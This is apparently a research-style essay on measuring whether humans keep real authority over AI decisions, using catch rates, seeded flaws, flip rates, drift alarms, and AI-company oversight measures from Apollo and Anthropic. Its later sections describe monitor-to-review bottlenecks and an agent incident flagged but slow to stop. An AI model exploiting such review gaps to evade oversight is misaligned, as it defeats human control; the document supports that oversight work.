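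Edits are also an ambiguous measure of who decides. A loan officer who rewrites every refusal letter has a high edit rate but doesn't change who gets a loan. The Zurich participants who predicted pupils' maths results adjusted 63 per cent of the recommendations without making them more accurate.

Asking approvers how much they rely on the AI gives only a rough measure of how much they actually do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the self-reports accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the recommendations. They accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in how often people used the AI's explanations. A survey might therefore reveal a difference between two large departments,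 but it is too imprecise for judging an individual approver.

Session records avoid the problem of faulty memory. Anthropic has had a model read and classify transcripts of Claude Code sessions, partly to find out who decides what. It checked the classifications against automatic logs, and more than 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This supports the model's account of what happened in a session, but influence is harder to verify. A transcript can show that the user agreed to the agent's proposal, but not what the user would have chosen if the agent had proposed something else.

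### Catch rate and false override rate

When proposals can be right or wrong, two rates describe an approver's performance. Her catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong proposals she rejects or corrects, and her false override rate, *f*, is the share of right ones she rejects or changes. The first loan officer has a *c* of 60 per cent and an *f* of zero, while the second has 3 per cent for both. If *e* is the AI's error rate, the override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*, so very different values of *c* and *f* can produce the same override rate, in this case 3 per cent.

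To calculate either rate, an organisation has to know which proposals were wrong. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record each defect in AI-generated work and whether it came to light during review, between review and production, or later. If reviewers find 30 defects and another 20 surface afterwards, the catch rate seems to be 60 per cent. But if a further 50 never surface, it is 30 per cent. This method therefore tends to overstate the catch rate. It also provides little information about false overrides, which seldom come to light.

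Experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers know the correct answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that people overrode wrong AI advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall reliance still improved by 2 to 4 percentage points when the AI explained itself. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. They may only have made people more willing to agree, which improves the overall score if most of the advice is right.

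### Ability to tell good from bad

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well an approver can tell good proposals from bad ones and how readily she approves them. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) applies the theory to airport screeners, who must decide within seconds whether a bag contains a prohibited item.

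The theory assumes that each proposal arouses some amount of suspicion. Wrong proposals arouse more on average than right ones, but the amounts overlap. The approver rejects a proposal when her suspicion passes a threshold, called the *criterion*. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more errors and also refuses more good proposals.

If suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong proposals, her ability is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

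*d′* = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the curve below it. For instance, *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. A common measure of readiness to approve is −½[*z*(*c*) + *z*(*f*)], which rises as the approver needs more suspicion before she rejects anything. Two officers can have the same ability and very different records:

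| | Approves readily | Rejects readily |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, *c* | 31% | 69% |
| False override rate, *f* | 2.3% | 16% |
| Ability, *d′* | −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5 | 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5 |
| Readiness to approve | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The officer on the right catches more than twice as many errors, but she is no better at telling errors from correct proposals. Telling staff to be more careful may only make them behave like her. Better information about applicants should raise *d′*, which measures the ability to tell the two apart.

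The officer who rejected files at random has a *d′* of zero. The officer who made no false overrides has no finite *d′*, because *z*(0) is negative infinity. The usual correction adds half a case to each count of rejections, which gives her a *d′* of about 3.5.

The assumption of equal spread often fails. Sterchi and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 31 professional screeners inspected images normally and also with instructions to reject more readily. Their *d′* fell when they rejected more, although their ability had presumably not changed. Prohibited items vary in how hard they are to spot, which probably makes suspicion vary more for bags that contain one. Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a measure that allows for this:

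*dₐ* = √[2/(1 + *s*²)] × [*z*(*c*) − *s* × *z*(*f*)]

where *s* is the spread of suspicion for harmless cases divided by the spread for harmful ones. A second experiment, with 124 screeners, put *s* at 0.5.

AI errors also vary in how hard they are to spot, from a misplaced decimal point to a debt missing from the file. Suppose an approver becomes stricter, and her *c* rises from 50 to 69 per cent and her *f* from 2.3 to 16 per cent. Her *d′* drops from 2.0 to 1.5, as if she had become worse at the job, but with *s* at 0.5, her *dₐ* is about 1.26 both times.

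### How far advice moves an answer

Another group of measures compares what people think before and after they see the AI's advice. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), much of this work grew out of research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and decides what to do. For numerical answers, the standard measure is the *weight of advice*:

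(final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

If a loan officer's initial credit limit is £10,000, the model's suggestion is £20,000 and her final limit is £16,000, the weight of the advice is 6,000/10,000, or 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The measure breaks down when the initial limit is close to the suggestion. With the same suggestion, an officer who moves from £19,900 to £20,200 scores 3, though she changed her limit by only £300.

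A high weight on the model's estimate isn't necessarily excessive. If the officer's errors and the model's are independent and average out to zero, the best weight is 0.5 when their typical errors are the same size and 0.8 when hers is twice the model's.

For choices between options, researchers use the *switch fraction*, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues refined this by asking who was right at the start:

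| Approver's first answer | AI's advice | Switches to the AI | Keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Good reliance on the AI | Too little reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Too much reliance | Good reliance on herself |

*Relative AI reliance* is the share of top-row cases in which she switches. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of bottom-row cases in which she keeps her answer. Physicians who consulted CORA, the system that cites medical guidelines, scored 0.64 on relative AI reliance and 0.65 on relative self-reliance.

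Adding the two scores together, as some researchers do with such measures, hides which mistake a person makes. The total is 1 for someone who always switches (1 and 0), someone who never switches (0 and 1) and someone who decides by coin toss. The total minus 1 equals how often people switch when the AI is right minus how often they switch when it is wrong. For the physicians, that was 64 minus 35, or 29 percentage points.

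Relative self-reliance also measures something different from the catch rate. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, and an approver who answers first is right on 60 of those cases. If she keeps her correct answer on 45 of the 60 and misses the other 55 errors, her relative self-reliance is 75 per cent, but her catch rate is 45 per cent. She switched from a correct answer to the AI's in 15 of the cases she missed. She missed the other 40 because she was wrong too, as the pathologists probably were on many of the AI errors they shared.

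These measures work only for decisions that have a right answer. They also require approvers to record their own answer before they see the proposal, which may change how the approvers work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds limited research on whether they are valid across different fields.

### Randomised proposals

When two options are both defensible, an organisation can still measure how much the AI affects the choice by deciding at random which option the AI favours. The *flip rate* is

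P(A | AI favours A) − P(A | AI favours B)

where the first term is the share of people who choose A when chance has made the AI favour it, and the second is the share who choose A when the AI favours B. If 90 per cent choose A in the first case and 18 per cent in the second, the flip rate is 72 percentage points.

If the AI favours each option half the time, the flip rate also determines the follow rate:

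follow rate = ½P(A | AI favours A) + ½[1 − P(A | AI favours B)] = (1 + flip rate)/2

A flip rate of 72 points therefore corresponds to a follow rate of 86 per cent. Herdağdelen and colleagues reported both figures for the analysts whose agents had hidden leanings.

The flip rate is easier to interpret because subtracting the second term removes the decisions that would come out as A whichever option the AI favoured. If nobody chooses an option merely to oppose the AI, a flip rate of 72 points means that the AI's leaning determined 72 per cent of the decisions. The other 28 per cent would have come out the same either way. Half of those match the AI's leaning by chance, which adds 14 points and brings the follow rate to 86 per cent.

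Without random assignment, a follow rate can be badly misleading. If 95 per cent of officers prefer A anyway and the model always recommends A, the follow rate will be 95 per cent even if nobody reads the model's advice. Dane County's judges made the decision the risk tool recommended in most of the cases where they had not seen its recommendation. An organisation that cannot randomise can sometimes compare cases just above and just below a score's cut-off.

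Detecting small effects requires many decisions. With 100 decisions for each leaning and a flip rate of about 72 points, the margin of error is roughly 10 points either way. Reliably detecting a 5-point influence could take about 1,600 decisions for each leaning. Researchers also learn less from ten decisions by one person than from one decision by each of ten people, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

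An organisation should randomise only between options it would accept, and hold the AI to the same honesty rules as the analysts' agents. Even then, letting a coin flip affect a real applicant's loan would be hard to justify. A bank could use closed files instead, although officers may take those less seriously.

A high flip rate shows that the AI had real authority over the choice, but not whether its influence was justified, because people may have been persuaded or may have just deferred. A low flip rate is also ambiguous, since it may come from independent thought or from stubbornness.

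### Seeded flaws

An organisation can measure its catch rate by planting errors, like the seeded flaws in the code-review experiment. Because it knows where the planted errors are, it doesn't have to wait for mistakes to surface.

Airports have done this for more than two decades. In Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), American aviation officials described a system that would insert fictional guns and other threats into X-ray images of passengers' bags and record how screeners responded. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries now require such systems.

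*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from a European airport, covering 1.2 million fictional threats and 728 screeners. The projection system's target was to insert one into 2.9 per cent of bags. Screeners knew they were being tested but not which bags contained a fictional threat. They pressed a button when they suspected a prohibited item, and the system immediately showed whether it was fictional.

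Scores on the fictional threats predicted who would do well in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79 per cent on average) than of the fictional ones. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that someone who catches 90 per cent of fictional threats will catch 90 per cent of real ones. The scores are better for comparing screeners with each other, or with themselves over time.

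Under a related American requirement, medical laboratories must analyse samples from an outside testing programme without knowing the correct results. In bacteriology, the programme must send at least five samples on each of at least three occasions a year, according to eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty*. CDC's *Regulations and Interpretive Guidelines for Laboratories and Laboratory Services* requires laboratories to test these samples the same way they test patients' specimens. Otherwise, a laboratory could assign its best technician to the test samples, and the results would show little about its ordinary work.

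Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite both precedents in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They propose that AI companies measure what share of deliberately flawed AI proposals staff override when the decision is reserved for people. They also propose seeding flaws across all AI activity and counting how many get past both automated monitors and human reviewers.

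That second test matters because a reviewer can catch only the flaws that reach her. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them after automated filtering. If, for example, monitors flag 90 per cent of flaws, the filter passes on half of those and reviewers recognise 60 per cent of the flaws they see, the whole process catches 27 per cent (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6). Testing only the reviewers would give a figure of 60 per cent.

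Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what these monitors flag. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands comes close, but in it hired testers, rather than a company's own reviewers, approved an agent's actions.

### Designing a seeded test

A fair test gives the approver enough information to find the flaw. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an audit of language models acting as overseers, shows one way to do this. A user asks for a restaurant that meets several criteria, and the assistant recommends one that meets either all of them or all but one. The reviews shown always include the passage that reveals the problem, so a careful overseer can find every planted error. A bank can also plant flaws that officers could discover only by phoning an employer, but it should score these separately, because officers who miss them may have been given too little information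 rather than been careless.

The test needs sound proposals as well as flawed ones, because an officer who rejects everything will catch every seeded flaw. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms properly because the airport's system recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. A bank could include recommendations that senior staff had independently confirmed, then calculate *d′* from the rates at which officers reject flawed and sound recommendations.

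Small tests give very uncertain results. If an officer catches 14 of 20 seeded flaws, her observed catch rate is 70 per cent, but a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 46 to 88 per cent. She could be missing more than half of all flaws or only one in eight. Catching 140 of 200 would narrow the interval to about 63 to 76 per cent.

Comparing individuals takes even more data. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. They found that about 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. If a test with reliability *r* becomes *k* times as long, the new reliability is

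*kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Making the test four times as long raises reliability from 0.7 to about 0.90, which is more suitable for decisions about someone's job. An officer who reviews 13,000 files a year would see 130 flaws if one file in every hundred had one. That may be enough to identify officers who need a closer look, but not to discipline them. The airport's figures are only a rough guide for a bank, since reliability also depends on how much the staff differ from one another.

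The number of images needed also depends on how difficult they are. As the airport's average catch rate rose towards 90 per cent, the number needed for a reliability of 0.7 increased from 93 to 189 per screener, probably because so many people scored near the top. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing easy images when the average approaches 90 per cent.

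Approvers who suspect a test will probably be more careful than usual. Buser and colleagues report that screeners in Riz à Porta and colleagues' study judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic. AI proposals should be easier to fake convincingly, because the model can write the flawed version in its usual style. But a flaw much cruder than the system's real mistakes will still stand out. Staff should know that tests happen, as the airport's screeners did, without knowing when.

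Seeding can also change the catch rate it is meant to measure. If 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong and the bank adds an equal number of flawed ones, officers encounter errors twice as often and may search harder, which could raise their catch rate above what it was before the programme.

Finally, the flaw must never take effect. At the airport, the fictional gun exists only on the screen, and a screener who spots it has to inspect the image again without it, because the bag could also contain a real weapon. A bank could hold each seeded file, remove the false recommendation after the officer responds, and ask her to decide again using the genuine one. It should also stop the flawed version from reaching other systems, such as the one that writes to customers. When a doctor has to act within seconds, there may be no time to withdraw the flaw safely, so it is better to run the test in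 a simulation.

### When review improves accuracy

Once an organisation knows *c*, *f* and *e*, it can work out whether review makes decisions more accurate. Take a case with two options, approve or deny, where rejecting the proposal means choosing the other one. Rejecting a wrong proposal turns an error into a correct decision, and rejecting a right one does the reverse. Review therefore improves accuracy only if

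*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and the approver catches 30 per cent of its errors but wrongly overrides 1 per cent of its correct proposals. In 10,000 decisions, she corrects 60 errors and creates 98 new ones, so accuracy falls from 98.0 to 97.6 per cent. She creates more errors than she corrects because her false override rate applies to 9,800 correct proposals, while her catch rate applies to only 200 wrong ones.

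Rearranging the condition shows that review helps only when the AI's error rate is above *f*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 3.2 per cent for this approver. For someone who overrides at random, *c* equals *f*, so review helps only if the AI is wrong more than half the time.

A skilled approver can avoid doing harm by rejecting very few proposals. If *e* is 5 per cent and *d′* is 1.5, with equal spreads, her most accurate threshold rejects only about 0.9 per cent of proposals. She then catches 11 per cent of errors and raises accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. From outside, she looks much like someone who approves everything without checking.

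The calculation treats approving a wrong proposal and refusing a right one as equally serious. If approving a wrong one is more than about 1.6 times as harmful, the approver in the first example is worth having, leaving aside the time she spends. A false override also does less harm when a refusal leads to a further check instead of the opposite decision, because it then only causes a delay. When there are more than two options, an approver may recognise that a proposal is wrong and still replace it with another wrong answer.

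Review can also protect against a failing AI. If the bank makes 10,000 decisions a month, and the model is wrong 2 per cent of the time for eleven months and 20 per cent of the time for one month, the approver adds about 420 errors in the eleven good months and removes 520 in the bad one. Her review therefore leaves the bank with about 100 fewer errors over the year, provided her catch rate holds up. This protection is worth less if the bank would quickly notice the failure without her.

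### The case for deference

Experiments suggest that people often make a good AI's decisions worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed differences in performance as *g*, roughly the gap between averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Combination of human and AI compared with | Result, *g* |
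|---|---|
| Human alone | +0.64 |
| Better of human and AI | −0.23 |
| Better of the two, where the AI is better alone | −0.54 |
| Better of the two, where the human is better alone | +0.46 |

In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks where people chose between set options (average effect −0.27), which is what most approvers do. In tasks that involved creating something, the average effect was positive but not clearly different from zero.

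In one research team's experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, and the two together were right 69 per cent of the time. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. To raise the AI's 73 per cent to 90, people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

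*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse the studies. As of October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35), so newer models had evidently not removed the problem. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

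These averages support deference where the AI is clearly better and the goal is to get a known answer right, but not everywhere. Only 171 of the newer results included how the AI performed alone, and effects varied widely between experiments. Comparing the combination with the better of the human and the AI also assumes that somebody knows in advance which is better. A bank with a new model may not know, and until it finds out, it could sensibly choose a combination that beats its officers. The averages also don't help with choices that have no right answer, where the issue is whose preferences should count.

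Even when an AI is accurate overall, human review can reduce errors if it is limited to the cases the AI most often gets wrong. Suppose that 1,000 of a bank's 10,000 applicants have unusual incomes and the model gets 11 per cent of them wrong, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. Its overall error rate is still 2 per cent. The approver who catches 30 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 1 per cent of correct proposals would add a net 38 errors by reviewing every file. If she reviewed only the unusual ones, she would correct 33 errors and create about 9, so the bank would make about 24 fewer errors than with no review, and she would read only a tenth of the files.

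## Detecting a shift of authority over time

Suppose a bank tests its loan officers with seeded flaws and they catch 50 per cent. If they caught 80 per cent when the bank introduced its credit model, real authority has shifted towards the model. If they caught 50 per cent from the start, the check was always weak and authority has not shifted. To tell which happened, the bank needs an earlier catch rate, which it will not have if it waits to start testing until somebody suspects a problem.

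### A register of decisions

A *decision register* lists the types of decision an organisation wants to watch and records who takes each step. An invented one for a bank might include these entries:

| Decision | Date | Initiates | Lists options | Recommends | Can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting a credit limit | January 2025 | Officer | Officer | Officer | Manager |
| Cutting a credit limit | January 2026 | Model | Model | Model | Manager |
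| Loan under £1,000 | January 2025 | Applicant | Officer | Model | Officer |
| Loan under £1,000 | January 2026 | Applicant | Model | Model | Nobody |

The manager can still refuse a cut in a credit limit, but the model now handles every earlier step. For small loans, the bank no longer requires human approval. The bank should record the date of each change, the reason for it and who authorised it. A signed decision to automate small loans would show that the bank delegated those approvals. If there is no record of anyone deciding that the model should choose whose credit to cut, that change may be the result of drift.

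The entries should describe what people do, which may differ from the written rules. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, suggests survey questions about high-stakes decisions at AI companies, and the same questions would suit a bank equally well. Staff say whether an AI system generated the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the decision, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. They also rate how crucial the AI was and describe how people oversaw it. A company could add these questions to its existing sign-off forms.

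The answers are subjective. Staff may play down the AI's part to protect their reputations, or may not notice it, like the analysts who rarely mentioned the agent when they justified their choices. The register can help a bank decide where to test for drift, but it cannot show who has real authority.

### Taking a baseline

The best time to measure a baseline is before officers see any recommendations. The bank can run the model in the background for a few months and compare its hidden recommendations with the officers' decisions. Suppose they match on 78 per cent of files, and on 86 per cent once the officers can see the recommendations. The 8-percentage-point difference is a first estimate of the model's influence.

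The bank can then keep hiding the recommendation on a small random share of files and repeat the comparison every quarter:

| Agreement with the model | At launch | Two years later, more influence | Two years later, same influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation hidden | 78% | 78% | 86% |
| Recommendation visible | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Difference | 8 points | 16 points | 8 points |

A bank that tracked only visible recommendations would see agreement rise to 94 per cent in both cases. In the last column, officers agree more often even when they can't see the recommendation, perhaps because the model has improved. They may also have learned to judge applicants the way the model does, like Baum and Laux's intensive-care clinician, so the comparison can miss influence that remains when the recommendation is hidden.

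The baseline for the catch rate has to come from early use, because officers cannot catch flaws in recommendations until they start seeing them. The first few weeks may be unrepresentative, since people new to a system can be unusually careful or confused by it. Pooling results from the first year avoids relying on those weeks alone. A bank that has used its model for five years can still take a baseline now, but it will be able to detect only further drift. If its officers have lost some of their unaided skill, hiding the recommendation will not reveal what they would have decided five years ago.

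### An alarm for a falling catch rate

Catch rates vary by chance, so the bank needs a rule for when a fall deserves investigation. Suppose it seeds 100 flaws each quarter, and its officers caught 240 of the 400 in the baseline year, or 60 per cent. If nothing changes, the standard error of a quarterly result is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

A *control chart* plots each quarter's result against a limit, usually three standard errors from the baseline. Here the lower limit is 60 − 14.7, or 45.3 per cent. A result below it would rarely occur by chance, but a catch rate that slips by a point or two each quarter could take years to fall that far.

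A *cumulative-sum alarm* detects a slow decline sooner because it adds up the shortfalls. If *x* is the number of flaws caught this quarter, the running total is

new total = old total + (60 − *x*) − 3

with any negative total reset to zero, so that good quarters do not build up credit against later bad ones. The 3 is an allowance for ordinary variation, set at half the size of the fall the bank most wants to detect, in this case six points. The bank investigates when the total exceeds 12.

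| Quarter | Flaws caught out of 100 | Shortfall minus allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 58 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 56 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 57 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 53 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 54 | 3 | 8 |
| 7 | 51 | 6 | 14 |

The cumulative sum raises the alarm in the seventh quarter, although no result has come near the control chart's limit. If the catch rate fell suddenly to 50 per cent and stayed there, the cumulative sum would take two or three quarters on average to raise the alarm, and the control chart would take five or six.

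With these settings, a false alarm would occur about once in 25 years. A bank that ran the test separately in 25 branches would get about one a year. Uncertainty in the baseline can make false alarms much more common. Officers whose true catch rate was 57.6 per cent could easily catch 240 flaws out of 400 in the baseline test, and the bank would then get a false alarm every four or five years. The calculation also assumes that chance affects each flaw separately, but a rumour that testing was under way could raise a whole quarter's result.

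### Other reasons for the numbers to move

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not what. A falling override rate is especially ambiguous, because it may mean that officers are checking less, that the model makes fewer errors or that applications have become easier. Testing officers on the same files each time helps to separate these explanations:

| What changed | Catch rate on the same test files | Other evidence |
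|---|---|---|
| Officers check less | Falls | The same officers catch fewer flaws than they used to |
| The model improves | Steady | Audits find fewer errors in its recommendations |
| Applications become easier | Steady | Override rates hold steady within each type of file |
| Less skilled staff join | Falls | Longer-serving officers catch as many flaws as before |

A change in the mix of cases can look like a large change in officers' behaviour. Suppose officers override 5 per cent of recommendations on simple cases and 15 per cent on complex ones. If half of the cases are simple, they override 10 per cent overall. If the share of simple cases rises to 90 per cent, they override 6 per cent overall, even though they treat each kind of case as before.

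Staff turnover can have a similar effect. If experienced officers catch 70 per cent of flaws and new ones catch 40 per cent, replacing a third of the experienced officers with new ones lowers the overall rate from 70 to 60 per cent without anyone becoming less careful. The bank has still lost some control over its lending, but it needs to train the new officers rather than find out why people have stopped checking.

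Aghion and Tirole's model implies that approvers check less when proposals improve, so a bank could find fewer errors in audits and, at the same time, see its approvers catch a smaller share of the errors in its test files.

### Judging the same item twice

A *repeated control item* is an unchanged case that people judge more than once. A bank could give its officers the same flawed and sound files each quarter, with new names and dates. If the officers' responses changed, neither a better model nor easier applications could explain it. The bank would have to replace some items, though, because officers might recognise a file and a new lending policy could change the right answer.

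*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) used a control item to test whether scientists' standards change. The study asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, they saw six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea from a recent paper in their field. The human-written idea was the same both times, but the researchers did not know it would return.

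On a scale from 0 to 10, ratings of the unchanged idea rose by an average of 0.44 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the true average change could be zero. Individual ratings varied much more. The correlation between a researcher's two ratings was 0.586, where 1 means everyone gave the same rating twice. This measure also counts any overall rise as disagreement. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed. One control item can therefore help track a group but is almost useless for tracking an individual.

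The control item also changed how Zhang and colleagues interpreted their other results. Between the two occasions, they tuned the AI's selection of ideas to match the first set of ratings, and the newly selected AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher. After they subtracted each researcher's change in rating for the unchanged idea, this gain became a loss of 0.16 points, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The change they subtracted may itself be due to chance, so the tuning may have worked, but the ratings do not show that it did.

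The study provides better evidence that ratings are inconsistent than that they drift in one direction. The participating researchers did not detectably change how much weight they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. The study also cannot show whether AI influenced their standards, because every participant saw AI-generated ideas. Zhang and colleagues think exposure to those ideas may have shifted the participants' baseline, but greater familiarity with the rating form could also explain the rise. Separating these explanations would require a second group, chosen at random, that rated only human-written ideas. The participants also had nothing to approve, so the study measured changes in judgement rather than in authority.

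### Who does the work at AI companies

AI companies have a particular reason to track drift because their systems increasingly help build their successors. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, which speeds up its work. It has not reached *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the company "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

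The research group Epoch AI proposed a scale for how far AI has taken over a research task. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after an American database of jobs and their tasks, breaks AI research and development into more than 60 tasks and rates each from 0 to 5:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | All of the work |
| 1, marginal | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up | The work, much as before |
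| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Lead most of the work and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts of the task | Direct it closely, make decisions and combine the parts |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5, autonomous | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

Anthropic used this scale to estimate that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories, 378 at the finest level of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The 26 per cent figure is for August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the measured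 work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

The steep rise is good evidence that Claude does more of the work. However, it may exaggerate the pace of change, because many tasks already close to level 4 could have reached it at about the same time. Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective", and Anthropic used its own model to make them. Anthropic could check their consistency by having each new version of the rating model rate the same old task records.

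The index shows much less about who decides. At level 4 a person still approves the result, but the task would get the same rating whether that person checked it carefully or rubber-stamped it. The scale therefore does not support the claim in Pistillo and colleagues' summary that the 26 per cent figure means companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment. Later in the same report, they call decision-making the least advanced part of the handover. They argue more convincingly that people probably no longer make smaller decisions when an AI completes most of a task by itself. In Anthropic's trial with analysts, the agent largely made such decisions.

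A task index could also miss the most important change. If three of the 378 categories were decisions about whether to train or release a model, handing all three to AI would move an equally weighted index by less than one percentage point. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* similarly warns that automating the last task that depends on people could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the metrics.

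### Apollo's measures of who decides

In their November 2026 report for Apollo Research, Pistillo and colleagues separate three things that companies can hand to AI agents: doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Decisions include setting the direction of research and authorising steps whose failure would be severe or hard to reverse, such as an expensive training run or a model release. By public accounts, chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and other people still set the broad direction and make the major go/no-go decisions. But in one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and setting the direction was the only meaningful role left for a person.

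The report proposes several measures that governments could ask companies to disclose. Four of them bear most directly on whether people keep control, and each leaves something out:

| Proposed measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of decisions reserved for people | Where people keep formal authority | Whether they use it |
| Share of seeded flawed proposals that people override | Whether approvers stop bad proposals | Influence over choices with several good answers |
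| Time to review and fix problems that monitors flag | Whether reviewers keep up | Whether they review well |
| Reserved decisions that an AI agent made anyway | Breaches of formal authority | Drift, because a person still signs |

Companies have not made clear which decisions they would reserve for humans however capable AI becomes. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic is considering requiring human review and approval of certain decisions but has not said which. They suggest a list that could include deploying a model inside the company, weakening the oversight of AI agents, and shutting down agents or training runs.

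The share of flawed proposals that people override comes closest to measuring real authority over these decisions, but a company may make only a few such decisions a year. If executives catch seven of ten deliberately planted flaws, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 35 to 93 per cent, so a quarterly alarm based on so few tests would be useless. The company could add exercises based on past decisions, although executives may behave differently when nothing is at stake.

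Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's trial with analysts to support this measure, but those analysts were choosing between defensible options, which had no flaws to catch. The flip rate would be the measure to use instead for a choice between two promising lines of research.

For setting direction, the report proposes tracking the automation level of each kind of task and how much computing power agents can use on experiments without approval. It also proposes that companies identify any line of research in which AI leads every task. If AI leads 26 per cent of tasks overall, it could lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in about a quarter of the projects and none in the rest. In the second case, people would have far less say over the projects AI leads entirely.

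The time measure covers the delay from an agent's action to a monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix. It does not include the time people spend on proposals awaiting their approval. In one incident disclosed by OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Pistillo and colleagues also consider a hypothetical incident that produces 5,000 flags. At Anthropic's usual rate of about 50 human reviews a week, clearing them would take almost two years, though staff could presumably work faster in an emergency. A company could shorten its review time by having people look less carefully, so review time is useful only alongside a catch rate.

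### Other metrics and outside checks

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, several of which could help explain a change in who decides. One uses software to track how researchers spend their time, including time spent reviewing AI output. If AI output triples while review time stays the same, people are probably checking each piece less closely. Another records which actions AI systems may take and what human approval each requires. Like Apollo's reserved list, this metric covers formal authority, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that the approval "could be perfunctory".

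The metrics are more informative in combination. Greater use of AI in high-stakes decisions is not necessarily a problem, but it would be worrying if defects in AI-generated work rose at the same time. Many of the metrics reveal automation only after it has happened, and companies would collect most of the data themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate its automation to avoid government intervention, so they recommend independent checks.

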